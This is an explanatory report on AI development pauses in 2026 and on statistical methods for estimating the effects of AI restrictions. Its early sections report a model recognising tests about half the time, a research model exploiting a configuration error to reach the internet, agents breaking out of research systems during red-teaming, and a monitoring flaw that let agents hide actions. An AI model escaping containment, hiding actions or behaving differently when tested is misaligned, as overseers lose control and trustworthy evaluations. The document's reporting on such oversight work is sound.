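These figures compare two models, not Astra before and after the pause. OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for Astra's improvement, so much of it would probably have happened without the pause. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

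About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and some reached the live internet.

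OpenAI's August work had therefore left ways for the model to get out. The new controls may have limited the damage, since OpenAI says it contained the September incident, but nobody can observe how far the model would have got without them.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. October is a rough estimate of when the model would otherwise have been released, but it comes from a press report.

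### Anthropic's measures

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei mentions another deployment pause besides the delay to pretraining (the first large stage of training), the halt to general releases and the 14-day wait before using a new model in research. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic has postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. CNA does not say how long that postponement will last. It reports that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

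Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. Moving staff off training would itself slow training, so the same decision may have caused both the delay and the extra safety work.

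The halt to general releases does not stop Anthropic from using better models itself. METR reviewed the company's research and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though METR is very unsure of that number.

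Six weeks of progress at 1.9 times the old rate equals about 11 weeks at the old rate. The pretraining delay sets Anthropic back by at most this much, because the company can keep improving the models it has already trained.

The 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, and it exempts safety research. If a new model finished training every six weeks, roughly the pace that METR's dates suggest, researchers would spend a third of their time using an older model than they otherwise could. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. At the same pace, a 60-day wait would always keep researchers at least one model behind. The rule adds less than 14 days of delay if Anthropic would have spent part of that time testing the model anyway.

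| Measure | Type and length | Stated use of the time | Claimed counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Development pause, two weeks, longer for the largest run | Isolating research systems, extending monitoring | No dates given for the planned runs |
| OpenAI's delay to Astra | Deployment pause, length unknown | Strengthening and testing safeguards | No release date given |
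| OpenAI's September training pause | Development pause, 11 days | Attacking its own systems and repairing them | Training would have continued |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Development pause, at least six weeks | Moving staff, securing model weights, improving alignment | Start in November |
| Anthropic's halt to general releases | Deployment pause, no end date | Improving misuse classifiers | No release date given |
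| Anthropic's research wait | Use restriction, 14 days per model | Studying the new model | Use as soon as training ends |

### Who could check

Outsiders can see whether a company is selling a model, but not whether it is training one. A data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express.

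METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each had a researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, soon after the Hugging Face break-in. They were there to test the monitoring system as it had stood up to 21 July, not to check whether training had stopped. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied both researchers on site, that OpenAI could redact the public summary, and that the two groups could not independently disclose what it had removed. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

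The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September work exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers then released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This is good evidence that OpenAI searched for weaknesses, but the company could have run the same search without stopping training.

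METR had broader access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, including data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Checking a training delay would require this kind of access, but it ended before the original November start date. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A list of reviews published by METR (2026) has no entry describing a check on a training pause.

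Both companies have since promised to give evaluators access like that of employees. The newsletter thezvi argues that evaluators are not getting all of that access, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

Researchers with full access could confirm from records of chip use that a run had stopped. But to show that the company would otherwise have started it in November, even they would need a training plan written before the decision to delay.

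### Google's gains during Anthropic's pause

Rodriguez explains the usual argument that each week one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. She notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. That rule shows that OpenAI takes the threat seriously, but not how much rivals gain from a pause.

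Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, a programming model. Google could not have trained these models in response to an essay published on 30 November. It might have brought a release forward after Anthropic's October stock market filing mentioned a delay, but nothing published suggests that it did.

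The spending data come from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. On Sunday 29 November, Google models accounted for 51.5% of the combined spending on Google and Anthropic models, up more than ten percentage points from a week earlier, according to CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports that Google's share was about a quarter a month earlier.

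That Sunday was the day before Amodei's essay, so customers were not reacting to it. Anthropic had updated its two strongest Claude lines only 20 days earlier, on 9 November, so a shortage of new models probably wasn't the cause either. OpenRouter's head of insights said developers were drawn mainly by Gemini's performance on complex programming tasks. Neon is also 25% cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5, though he thought price mattered less. Sunday's users may also include more hobbyists and fewer businesses than a weekday's.

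Google's share can rise without any fall in spending on Anthropic's models. Suppose developers spent $25 on Google's models for every $75 on Anthropic's. If spending on Google's models rose to $80 and spending on Anthropic's stayed at $75, Google's share would rise from 25% to 52%. The published shares don't show how much of the change came from customers leaving Anthropic.

OpenRouter also covers only a small part of the market. Zonebourse cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that large companies direct 55% of their spending on model access to Anthropic and 9% to Google. These companies probably switch more slowly than developers who can pick another model from a menu, so Anthropic might lose little of their business during a short pause but could lose much more during a long one.

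To estimate how much Google gained from the pause, a researcher would need daily spending in dollars, split between programming and other uses, and the date Anthropic would have released its next model without the pause. The effect of the pause would begin on that date, and any earlier gain would be due to Google's own products.

Anthropic's share price is even less informative. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. But the shares had already fallen below their initial price of $83 in the week before the essay, according to UNN, and a sell-off in AI shares had pushed the whole American market down. The usual method estimates how a share normally moves with the market and attributes the rest of the day's movement to the news. Anthropic had been listed for only six trading days,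 too few to estimate that normal relationship. The essay also proposed new laws for the whole industry, so even a clear movement on 30 November would not isolate the cost of the delay.

### Chinese laboratories and American releases

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that if American companies delay releasing models, their lead over Chinese laboratories may shrink less than many people expect, because Chinese laboratories learn from those releases.

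Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, this should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese laboratories also gain from buying training data a few months later, when it is cheaper, and from copying proven methods and stealing secrets. It concludes that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow.

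If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would also get the material they learn from six months later, so the gap between the American and Chinese models on sale might hardly change.

A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose Chinese laboratories start seven months behind and could never be more than 13.5 months behind the best American model, whether or not it is on sale. Let D be the extra delay in months and s the share of it that Chinese laboratories lose in their own progress. Once they have adjusted, their lag behind the newest released American model is:

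Lag = (the smaller of 7 + s × D and 13.5) − D

| Extra release delay | Chinese laboratories lose all of it (s = 1) | They lose half (s = 0.5) | They lose none (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months behind | 5.5 months behind | 4 months behind |
| 6 months | 7 months behind | 4 months behind | 1 month behind |
| 12 months | 1.5 months behind | 1 month behind | 5 months ahead |

ChinaTalk's example is the six-month delay with s = 1. Even in that column, each month of delay beyond about six and a half loses a full month to Chinese laboratories, because they would by then be relying entirely on their own work. The table describes the models that customers can buy, but the American companies' technical lead doesn't shrink in any of these cases, because they keep training. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on AI-assisted research to reduce that lead, though probably not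 eliminate it.

The share s is the weakest number because IFP based it on scarce evidence, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. IFP's calculation puts Chinese laboratories 6.5 months behind, close to Epoch's seven, but this could be because a mistake about computing power cancels out a mistake about distillation. Chinese laboratories may also use their chips more efficiently, in which case they depend less on American models. ChinaTalk rejects this explanation because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more improvements.

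American companies may also be blocking distillation without delaying releases. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%. If such defences last, Chinese laboratories will learn little from new releases even without a delay, and the effects of a delay would look more like the right-hand column. ChinaTalk doubts they will last. Resellers still offer access to Claude, and although companies now hide a model's reasoning, developers can still see the actions it takes when it writes code. Chinese laboratories can train on those actions and check the results by running the code.

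Chinese laboratories might also work harder when they see a chance to overtake. The New Indian Express describes a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of a two-player race in which the trailing player can speed up when the leader pauses. The table holds effort constant.

ChinaTalk's argument is about a delay by all the leading American companies, but Anthropic stopped general releases by itself. Google kept selling new models that Chinese laboratories could learn from. For a pause by one company, s is probably close to zero, and the company's American rivals are the more immediate threat to its sales.

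### Why the timing biases comparisons

A developer that chooses its own dates can pause when it costs least. Suppose a two-week pause costs a company $10 million in sales when no rival is launching a product and $100 million when one is, and that the two situations are equally common. If the company pauses only when no rival is launching, the recorded cost of each pause will be $10 million. If a law fixed the dates in advance, each pause would cost the company $55 million on average.

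Anthropic says that no safety incident prompted its delay, but outsiders can't tell how much it lost by stopping in November. If it had planned to train its next model on new secure clusters that weren't ready, the run would have started late anyway.

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. The company describes the August pause as a commitment it put into action after the Hugging Face incident, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes it as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The September pause followed another incident. If customers left because of the break-in, the pause would look more expensive than it was. Its benefits may also look too large, because a company that has just discovered a serious fault has more to repair than one that stops on a routine date.

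The two companies also made opposite choices in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Anthropic is a poor control for OpenAI because the companies had different models and incidents, and the reasons for each company's choice also affect its later safety record and sales.

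The 14-day wait is easier to study because Anthropic has to apply it to every model that advances the frontier, although the company decides which models qualify. It could measure the wait's effect by giving a new model to a random half of its research teams after 14 days and to the rest after 28. The difference in their progress over those two weeks would estimate how much early access speeds up research. The estimate would be too low if teams shared results, so it would be better to randomise whole groups of teams that work together.

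## When different restrictions can be combined into one estimate

Each estimate so far concerns one restriction, one service or one company, and most are imprecise. Combining them would reduce the influence of chance and could show whether a result holds in more than one setting. But an average helps a decision-maker only if the restrictions are alike in the ways that matter, and terms like "pause" and "ban" cover measures that work very differently.

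### One name for several measures

Causal estimates rely on the *consistency assumption*, which is that the outcome researchers observe in a treated person is that person's outcome under the treatment as the study defines it. The assumption fails if the definition covers several versions of the treatment with different results, because each person then has more than one possible outcome under "the treatment". In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) use the example of an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. If the surgeons differ in skill, a patient could have a different outcome with each one.

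Differences between restrictions can matter for one outcome and not for another. A programmer who loses access to a chatbot may lose the same amount of work whether a regulator or the developer switched it off. The difference may matter much more to investors, because a regulator's order could signal more orders to come.

Suppose that ten staged releases each cut misuse by 20% and that ten bans each raise it by 10%, perhaps because banned users move to chatbots without safety filters. The pooled effect is a 5% cut, since (10 × −20% + 10 × 10%) ÷ 20 = −5%, but none of the twenty restrictions had that effect. A government that relied on the pooled figure when planning a ban would expect misuse to fall, but it would rise. The figure also depends on how many restrictions of each type are included. With fifteen staged releases and five bans, it would be a 12.5% cut, although neither measure had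 become more effective.

VanderWeele and Hernán show that an estimate pooled across versions of a treatment can still have a precise meaning. It compares what would happen if everyone received the version that current practice would give them with what would happen if nobody were treated. This is useful to a patient who can't choose the surgeon, and would be useful to an investor who wants to know what the next AI restriction might do but has no say in its design. A regulator chooses the version, so it needs to know the effects of particular versions rather than their average.

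Even to estimate the average effect, researchers need to adjust for anything that affects both whether a place acts and which version of the restriction it picks. Suppose ten countries with strong regulators would always choose staged release, and ten with weak regulators would always choose a ban. Nine countries with strong regulators act, but only one with a weak regulator does. The average effect among those ten is correctly estimated as a 17% cut. If all twenty acted, the average would be a 5% cut, but a researcher who ignored the strength of the regulators would predict 17% for all twenty.

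Grouping different restrictions can also create patterns that don't exist, as Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026) show in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, a paper on American state laws. Suppose staged releases cut a harm by 20% and bans raise it by 10%, in rich and poor countries alike. If eight of ten restrictions in rich countries are staged releases and the rest are bans, the average effect there is a 14% cut. If only two of ten are staged releases in poor countries, the average effect there is a 4% rise. Restrictions then seem to backfire in poor countries, but only because those countries use more bans.

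*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) notes that an estimate that averages over versions of a treatment applies only where the mix of versions is the same. Its example is starting to breastfeed, which covers both mothers who continue for at least three months and mothers who stop sooner. "Starting a pause" is just as ambiguous, since some pauses last eleven days and others nine months.

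Some epidemiologists think this demand for precision goes too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that it would stop researchers from studying obesity as a cause of death, because people can lose weight in many ways. This objection is weaker for AI restrictions, because somebody decided on each one and researchers can usually describe what that person did.

### A coding scheme for restrictions

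Researchers can keep track of versions by recording the same seven features of every restriction. The table does this for three episodes from earlier sections.

| Feature | Possible codes | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | Developer, regulator, other government body, court, employer or school | Regulator | Government | Developer |
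| What is blocked | Whole service, some models, one function | Whole service | Two models | Larger versions of one model |
| Who is covered | Everyone, one country, one group, everyone except vetted users | One country | Everyone | Everyone except research partners |
| Length | Number of days, and whether people knew the end date | Four weeks, end unknown | Up to 19 days, end unknown | About nine months, in steps |
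| Warning | Days between announcement and start | One | None | Not applicable, since the public had no access to lose |
| Substitutes | None, weaker or equal, from the same company or a rival | Copilot for code, few other chatbots | Opus 4.8, from the same company | Smaller versions of GPT-2 |
| Reversibility | Whether access can return, and whether the developer can withdraw it again | Access returned, and OpenAI could withdraw it | Access returned on new terms, and Anthropic could withdraw it | OpenAI could not recall a published model |

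Coders should record what users experienced as well as the wording of an order. Italy's authority told OpenAI to limit its processing of personal data, but users found the whole service blocked. Rubinstein and colleagues similarly note that American laws with identical texts can differ in funding and enforcement.

Advance warning of a restriction needs its own code because it affects the baseline. *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes for Staggered-Adoption Policy Evaluation* (2026) lists the usual assumption that a future policy can't affect current outcomes. Suppose people normally send 100 prompts a month, send 120 in the month before an announced ban because they hurry to finish work, and send 70 during it. The ban cut use by 50 prompts compared with the month before it, but by 30 compared with normal use. The baseline should therefore end when people learn of the ban, not when it starts.

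The scheme can't yet be used to estimate how much each feature changes the effect. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical research, repeat the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each characteristic in such an analysis. Seven features would need at least 70 comparable studies, far more than exist for AI restrictions. For now the codes mainly help researchers decide which restrictions not to combine. Researchers should assign the codes before they look at the results, or they may be tempted to choose groups that give the answer they want.

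### How much the effects vary

A *meta-analysis* combines estimates from several studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. A *fixed-effect* analysis usually assumes that every study estimates the same effect. A *random-effects* analysis assumes that the true effects differ and follow a bell-shaped distribution with average μ and standard deviation τ.

I² is the statistic that researchers most often quote to describe such differences. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences in true effects and not from chance:

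I² = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the typical standard error of a single study. In the invented example the true effects are −20% and +10%, so τ is 15 points. If each study has a standard error of 5 points, I² is 225 ÷ 250, or 90%. If smaller studies raise the standard error to 15 points, I² falls to 50%, and at 30 points it is 20%. The true effects differ by the same amount in all three cases, so a low I² may only mean that the studies are imprecise.

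Deeks and colleagues give rough ranges for interpreting I², such as 30% to 60% for moderate variation. The ranges overlap, and *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* reports that the statistic's developers never meant them as rules for deciding whether to pool studies.

A *prediction interval* is more useful because it estimates the range of true effects in comparable studies, in the units of the outcome:

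Prediction interval = M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

M is the pooled average, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of studies falls. With twenty restrictions, a standard error of 5 points in each study and τ of 15, the confidence interval for the average runs from a 12% cut to a 2% rise, and the prediction interval runs from a 37% cut to a 27% rise. More studies would narrow the confidence interval because they reduce uncertainty about the average, but they would not make bans and staged releases have the same effect.

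Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, suggest also reporting what share of comparable studies would show a benefit or harm large enough to matter. They apply this to 22 studies of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. Quality of life improved by an average of 7.4 points on a scale from 0 to 105 (confidence interval 4.5 to 10.3). They expect an improvement of at least five points in about 65% of comparable studies and a worsening of at least five points in about 3%.

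The same calculation misleads for the twenty AI restrictions because their effects form two clusters rather than a bell curve. It implies that nearly half of comparable restrictions would have an effect between a 15% cut and a 5% rise in misuse, but none of the twenty had an effect in that range. It also implies that 37% would raise misuse, but half of the twenty did. A prediction interval shows that effects vary around the pooled average, but researchers have to look at the individual restrictions to see the pattern.

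Deeks and colleagues recommend prediction intervals only when there are about five or more studies, because with fewer the interval can be far too wide or too narrow. They also warn that an average can mislead when studies disagree about the direction of an effect. Such reversals are rare in medicine, which some people use as an argument for reporting the overall average. There are too few estimates of AI restrictions to know whether reversals are rare there too, and one could plausibly occur if a restriction moves users to products with fewer safeguards.

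### Partial pooling

Researchers don't have to choose between one number for everything and a separate number for each restriction. In a *hierarchical model*, each restriction has its own true effect, and these effects vary around a group average. Estimates from imprecise studies move towards the average, while precise ones stay close to their own data. This is *partial pooling*:

Partly pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

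Suppose staged releases cut misuse by 20% on average, and true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation, τ, of 5 percentage points. A new study finds a 40% cut, with a standard error of 10 points. Its weight w is 5² ÷ (5² + 10²), or 0.2, so the partly pooled estimate is a 24% cut. If the standard error were only 2 points, w would be 0.86 and the estimate would be a 37% cut. Setting τ to zero gives complete pooling, and a very large τ leaves every estimate almost unchanged.

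The method assumes that the members of a group are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results researchers had no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. Grouping a ban with staged releases breaks this assumption. Suppose a ban's own estimate is a 10% rise in misuse, with a standard error of 15 points, and the mixed group has an average of −5% and a τ of 15 points. The ban's estimate and the group average each get a weight of one half, so the wrong grouping shrinks the estimated rise to 2.5%, a quarter of its original size.

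A better model estimates separate averages for bans and staged releases and partially pools the estimates within each type. This requires several restrictions of each type. With only two or three, the data provide little information about τ, so the result depends mainly on what the researcher assumes about it.

### Restrictions that begin on different dates

Places often adopt similar restrictions at different times. For example, one school might ban chatbots a term before another. Researchers have long combined such cases in a *two-way fixed-effects* regression, which subtracts each place's average and each period's average and estimates the restriction's effect from the variation that remains. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the result is a weighted average of many simple comparisons. Some of these use places that have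 already acted as the comparison group for places that act later. If the effect of the early restrictions is still growing, that growth is subtracted from the estimated effect of the later ones.

The table shows invented counts of misuse in three places. Without any restriction, every count would have been 100.

| Place | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, restricts from period 2 | 100 | 90 | 60 | −10, then −40 |
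| B, restricts from period 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| C, never restricts | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |

The restrictions reduced misuse every time, by 20 on average, but a two-way fixed-effects regression on A and B alone estimates an increase of 5. Between periods 1 and 2, misuse fell by 10 in A and stayed level in B, which gives a correct estimate of −10. Between periods 2 and 3, it fell by 10 in B and by 30 in A. Subtracting A's change from B's gives −10 − (−30) = +20. The regression weights the two comparisons equally, which averages to +5. Adding C changes the estimate to −10, which has the right sign but is half the true average.

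If A's restriction had cut misuse by 10 in both periods, both comparisons would have given −10. The error arises only when the restrictions start on different dates and their effects change over time.

*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2021) avoids the bad comparisons by comparing only with places that have not yet acted or never do. It estimates a separate effect for each group of places that started together, in each later period. With C as the comparison, this gives −10 and −40 for A and −10 for B, which the researcher can then average. The method doesn't work if every place restricts at once, because no unrestricted place is left to compare with.

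Restrictions that began at different times are also hard to combine, and no estimator removes this difficulty. Rubinstein and colleagues explain that an effect may grow because the measure has been in force longer or because conditions have changed, and the data can't separate the two without further assumptions. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) mentions a proposal to treat different starting times as different versions of a treatment. This makes sense for AI, because a four-week ChatGPT ban in 2023 removed a tool that was new to most people, while the same ban today would remove one that many firms have built into their work.

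### Measures that arrive together

In spring 2020 European governments introduced several measures against COVID-19 within days or weeks of one another. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues estimated the effects of five measures, from advice on social distancing to lockdown, using deaths in 11 countries up to early May (*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, 2020). Their hierarchical model allowed transmission to change only when a measure began. They attributed an 81% cut in transmission to lockdown and very little to the other measures.

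Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) replied in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. They accepted that the measures had slowed the virus, but concluded from simulations with the original code that nobody could reliably separate the individual effects. For example, in Sweden, which had no lockdown, the model attributed most of the fall in transmission to a ban on public events, a measure that seemed to do almost nothing in the other ten countries.

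If two measures start three days apart and transmission then falls by 80%, one measure may have caused the whole drop, or each may have cut transmission by 55%, which also leaves about a fifth (0.45 × 0.45). Deaths follow infections by several weeks and with varying delays, so data on deaths can hardly distinguish these possibilities.

In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) estimated the effect of each measure separately, using data from 41 countries that had used the measures in varied orders and combinations.

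| Measure | Estimated cut in transmission |
|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to ten people | 42% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% |
| Closing most non-essential businesses | 27% |
| Ordering people to stay at home, on top of the other measures | 13% |

Brauner and colleagues reported one estimate for closing schools and universities because most countries had closed both at about the same time, so they could not separate the two effects. Their interval for the stay-at-home order ran from a 5% increase in transmission to a 31% reduction.

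Multiplying the shares of transmission that remain after each measure (0.58 × 0.62 × 0.73 × 0.87) gives 23%, a joint cut of 77%. This is close to the effect that Flaxman and colleagues had attributed to lockdown alone. The two teams largely agree on the combined effect but disagree on how much each measure contributed, and "lockdown" meant more in the earlier study, where it could include closing shops as well as staying at home. Adding more countries helped separate the effects of the measures, but only where governments had made different choices.

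AI restrictions often come in packages too. Grok's paywall and its block on editing pictures of real people began within five days of each other, and Fable 5 returned with new filters, prices and data terms. With a good comparison group, researchers could estimate the effect of a whole package. To estimate the effect of each part, they would need other cases in which a company introduced one part without the rest.

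### The law-by-law alternative

*The Science of Gun Policy*, a review by Smart, Morral and colleagues (2023) at the American research organisation RAND, rates the evidence separately for each class of gun law and each outcome, rather than estimating one effect of "gun control". It concludes, for example, that laws requiring owners to keep guns away from children reduce firearm suicides among young people, and that "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force without first trying to retreat, increase firearm homicides. One average for all gun laws would mix restrictions with laws that loosen them.

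The drawback is that many combinations of law and outcome have few good studies, so RAND has to call much of the evidence inconclusive. Even laws in a narrow class can have different effects. Rubinstein and colleagues, most of whom also work at RAND, discuss state databases that record prescriptions for drugs such as opioids. Some states require doctors to check the database before prescribing, and others only require them to register. Studies suggest that compulsory checks reduce opioid prescribing more, so a variable that records only whether a state has a database would mix the two effects.

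Splitting the laws more finely makes their effects harder to detect. Rubinstein and colleagues calculate that if 25 states, chosen at random, adopted a policy and 25 did not, a study could reliably detect only large effects, above 0.8 standard deviations. If researchers then looked separately at states with and without some characteristic, the effect would have to exceed about 1.2 standard deviations. Researchers may pool different laws mainly to get enough cases, but pooling improves precision only if the laws have similar effects.

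### When to pool, partly pool or keep apart

Before combining estimates, researchers should name the decision that the result will inform. Deeks and colleagues accept the complaint that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges, but add that this may be reasonable when the question is about fruit. A question about "restrictions" in general is rarely useful to someone choosing between a ban and a staged release.

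| Approach | Conditions | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Same outcome, independent studies, and the same codes on every feature likely to change the effect | Trials of the same rule on the same model in similar workplaces |
| Partly pool | Same type of restriction and same outcome, but different places or lengths, with about five estimates or more | Outages of one service, or chatbot bans in many schools |
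| Keep apart | Different mechanisms, outcomes or substitutes, or a real chance of opposite effects | National bans, trusted access and withdrawals of a single model |

Outages come closest to meeting the conditions for partial pooling. Xiaoxue He's study of share trading covers 21 ChatGPT outages of very different lengths. A hierarchical model could give each outage its own effect, and the ten-per-characteristic guideline would allow researchers to examine two features, such as length and whether rival chatbots were working. Treating the eight outages studied by Cheng and colleagues as new evidence would probably count some outages twice, because both studies cover major ChatGPT failures in 2023.

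Italy's ban and the suspension of Fable 5 shouldn't be combined into one estimate, because they are coded differently for what was blocked and what substitutes users had. The three GitHub estimates for Italy shouldn't be averaged either, because they all measure the same ban and averaging them would hide their disagreement without explaining it.

METR's two trials with programmers had similar designs but apparently opposite results. The tools had changed in between, so the starting date matters when deciding whether to combine the trials. The later trial's two groups used AI in the same period. Pooling them in the usual way gives a saving of about 6% of working time, between the 18% for returning developers and the 4% for new ones. Pooling averages out chance errors, so the combined figure is more precise than either estimate. But it doesn't remove a bias that both estimates share, as they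 would if both groups held back the tasks on which AI helps most.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much misuse staged release or trusted access has prevented, so there are no results to pool yet.

Many restrictions will remain single cases, and for these Rubinstein and colleagues recommend a range for each place instead of an average across places. Suppose a difference-in-differences estimate is that a national ban reduced output by 8%, but in the year before the ban, the gap between the country and its comparison group moved by up to three percentage points for no known reason. If a shift of that size could have happened again during the ban, the loss lies between 5% and 11%. If the shift could have been three times as large, the range runs from a 17% loss to a 1% gain, so the ban may not have reduced output. This range is less tidy than a pooled average, but it describes an actual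 restriction, and readers can see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

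## Findings from medicine

Health regulators have paused vaccines, sped up drug approvals and limited risky medicines to registered patients. Researchers have studied the results for decades, so medicine has estimates that AI lacks, such as how much a vetting scheme reduces harm. These estimates are useful for AI only if the restriction works similarly in both fields.

### The transfer test

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) study *transportability*, or when researchers can apply an effect measured in experiments on one population to another that they can only observe. Their method starts with a diagram of what causes what, marks where the two populations may differ, and then determines whether the effect carries over and which data from the new population this requires.

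In the simplest case, the populations differ only in their mix of people. For example, a vaccine pause might lower uptake by 2 points among people who trust the regulator and by 12 points among everyone else. Where 80% of people trust the regulator, uptake would fall by 4 points on average (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12). Where only 40% do, it would fall by 8. This reweighting assumes that trusting people react the same way in both places. It can't turn a result about vaccines into one about chatbots, because the two cases differ in far more than their mix of people.

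The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a cause produces its effect only together with other conditions, which she calls support factors. For example, a rule that pharmacists must check a register works only if patients can't easily get the drug elsewhere. Five such conditions matter most for AI restrictions:

1. The restriction works through the same mechanism in both fields.
2. People can get round it about as easily.
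3. They have similar substitutes.
4. Authorities can reverse it, and users can return, about as easily.
5. Researchers can count the outcome in both fields.

If a medical finding meets all five conditions, the size of the effect may carry over to AI. If the mechanism matches but other conditions differ, only the direction of the effect may carry over. If the mechanism differs, the finding is just an analogy.

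### Vaccine pauses

In March 2021 many European countries suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine after 30 reports of blood clots among about five million recipients. Most resumed about a week later. US regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April after six cases of blood clots and lifted the pause on 23 April. Critics feared that the pauses would damage confidence in all COVID-19 vaccines.

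Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, used difference-in-differences to compare 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not. They estimate that the pause lowered the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine by 0.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The p-value of 0.86 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so a moderate drop is still possible.

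Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, surveyed 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries about whether they intended to get vaccinated. After the suspensions, the share who said they were unlikely to do so rose by five to seven percentage points more in the 17 countries that suspended the vaccine than in the others. The five-point figure comes from models that adjust for trust in institutions. If the suspensions reduced trust, that adjustment removes part of their effect.

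Both results could be right. The survey ended 12 days after most of the suspensions, and people may have changed their minds later. Vaccines were also scarce. If 300 people are waiting for 100 doses and a tenth of them drop out, the clinic still uses every dose. Lower demand would reduce uptake only once supply caught up, possibly after the uptake data end in early May. People in countries that did not pause also heard the news, which would shrink the difference in both studies.

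When Italy suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for four days, many people avoided it afterwards but still got vaccinated. *Climbing the 'ladder of intrusiveness'* reports that 20% of Italians with an AstraZeneca booking cancelled after the suspension, and that AstraZeneca injections stayed lower for weeks. Deiana and co-authors found that Italians switched to the Pfizer vaccine, according to *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*.

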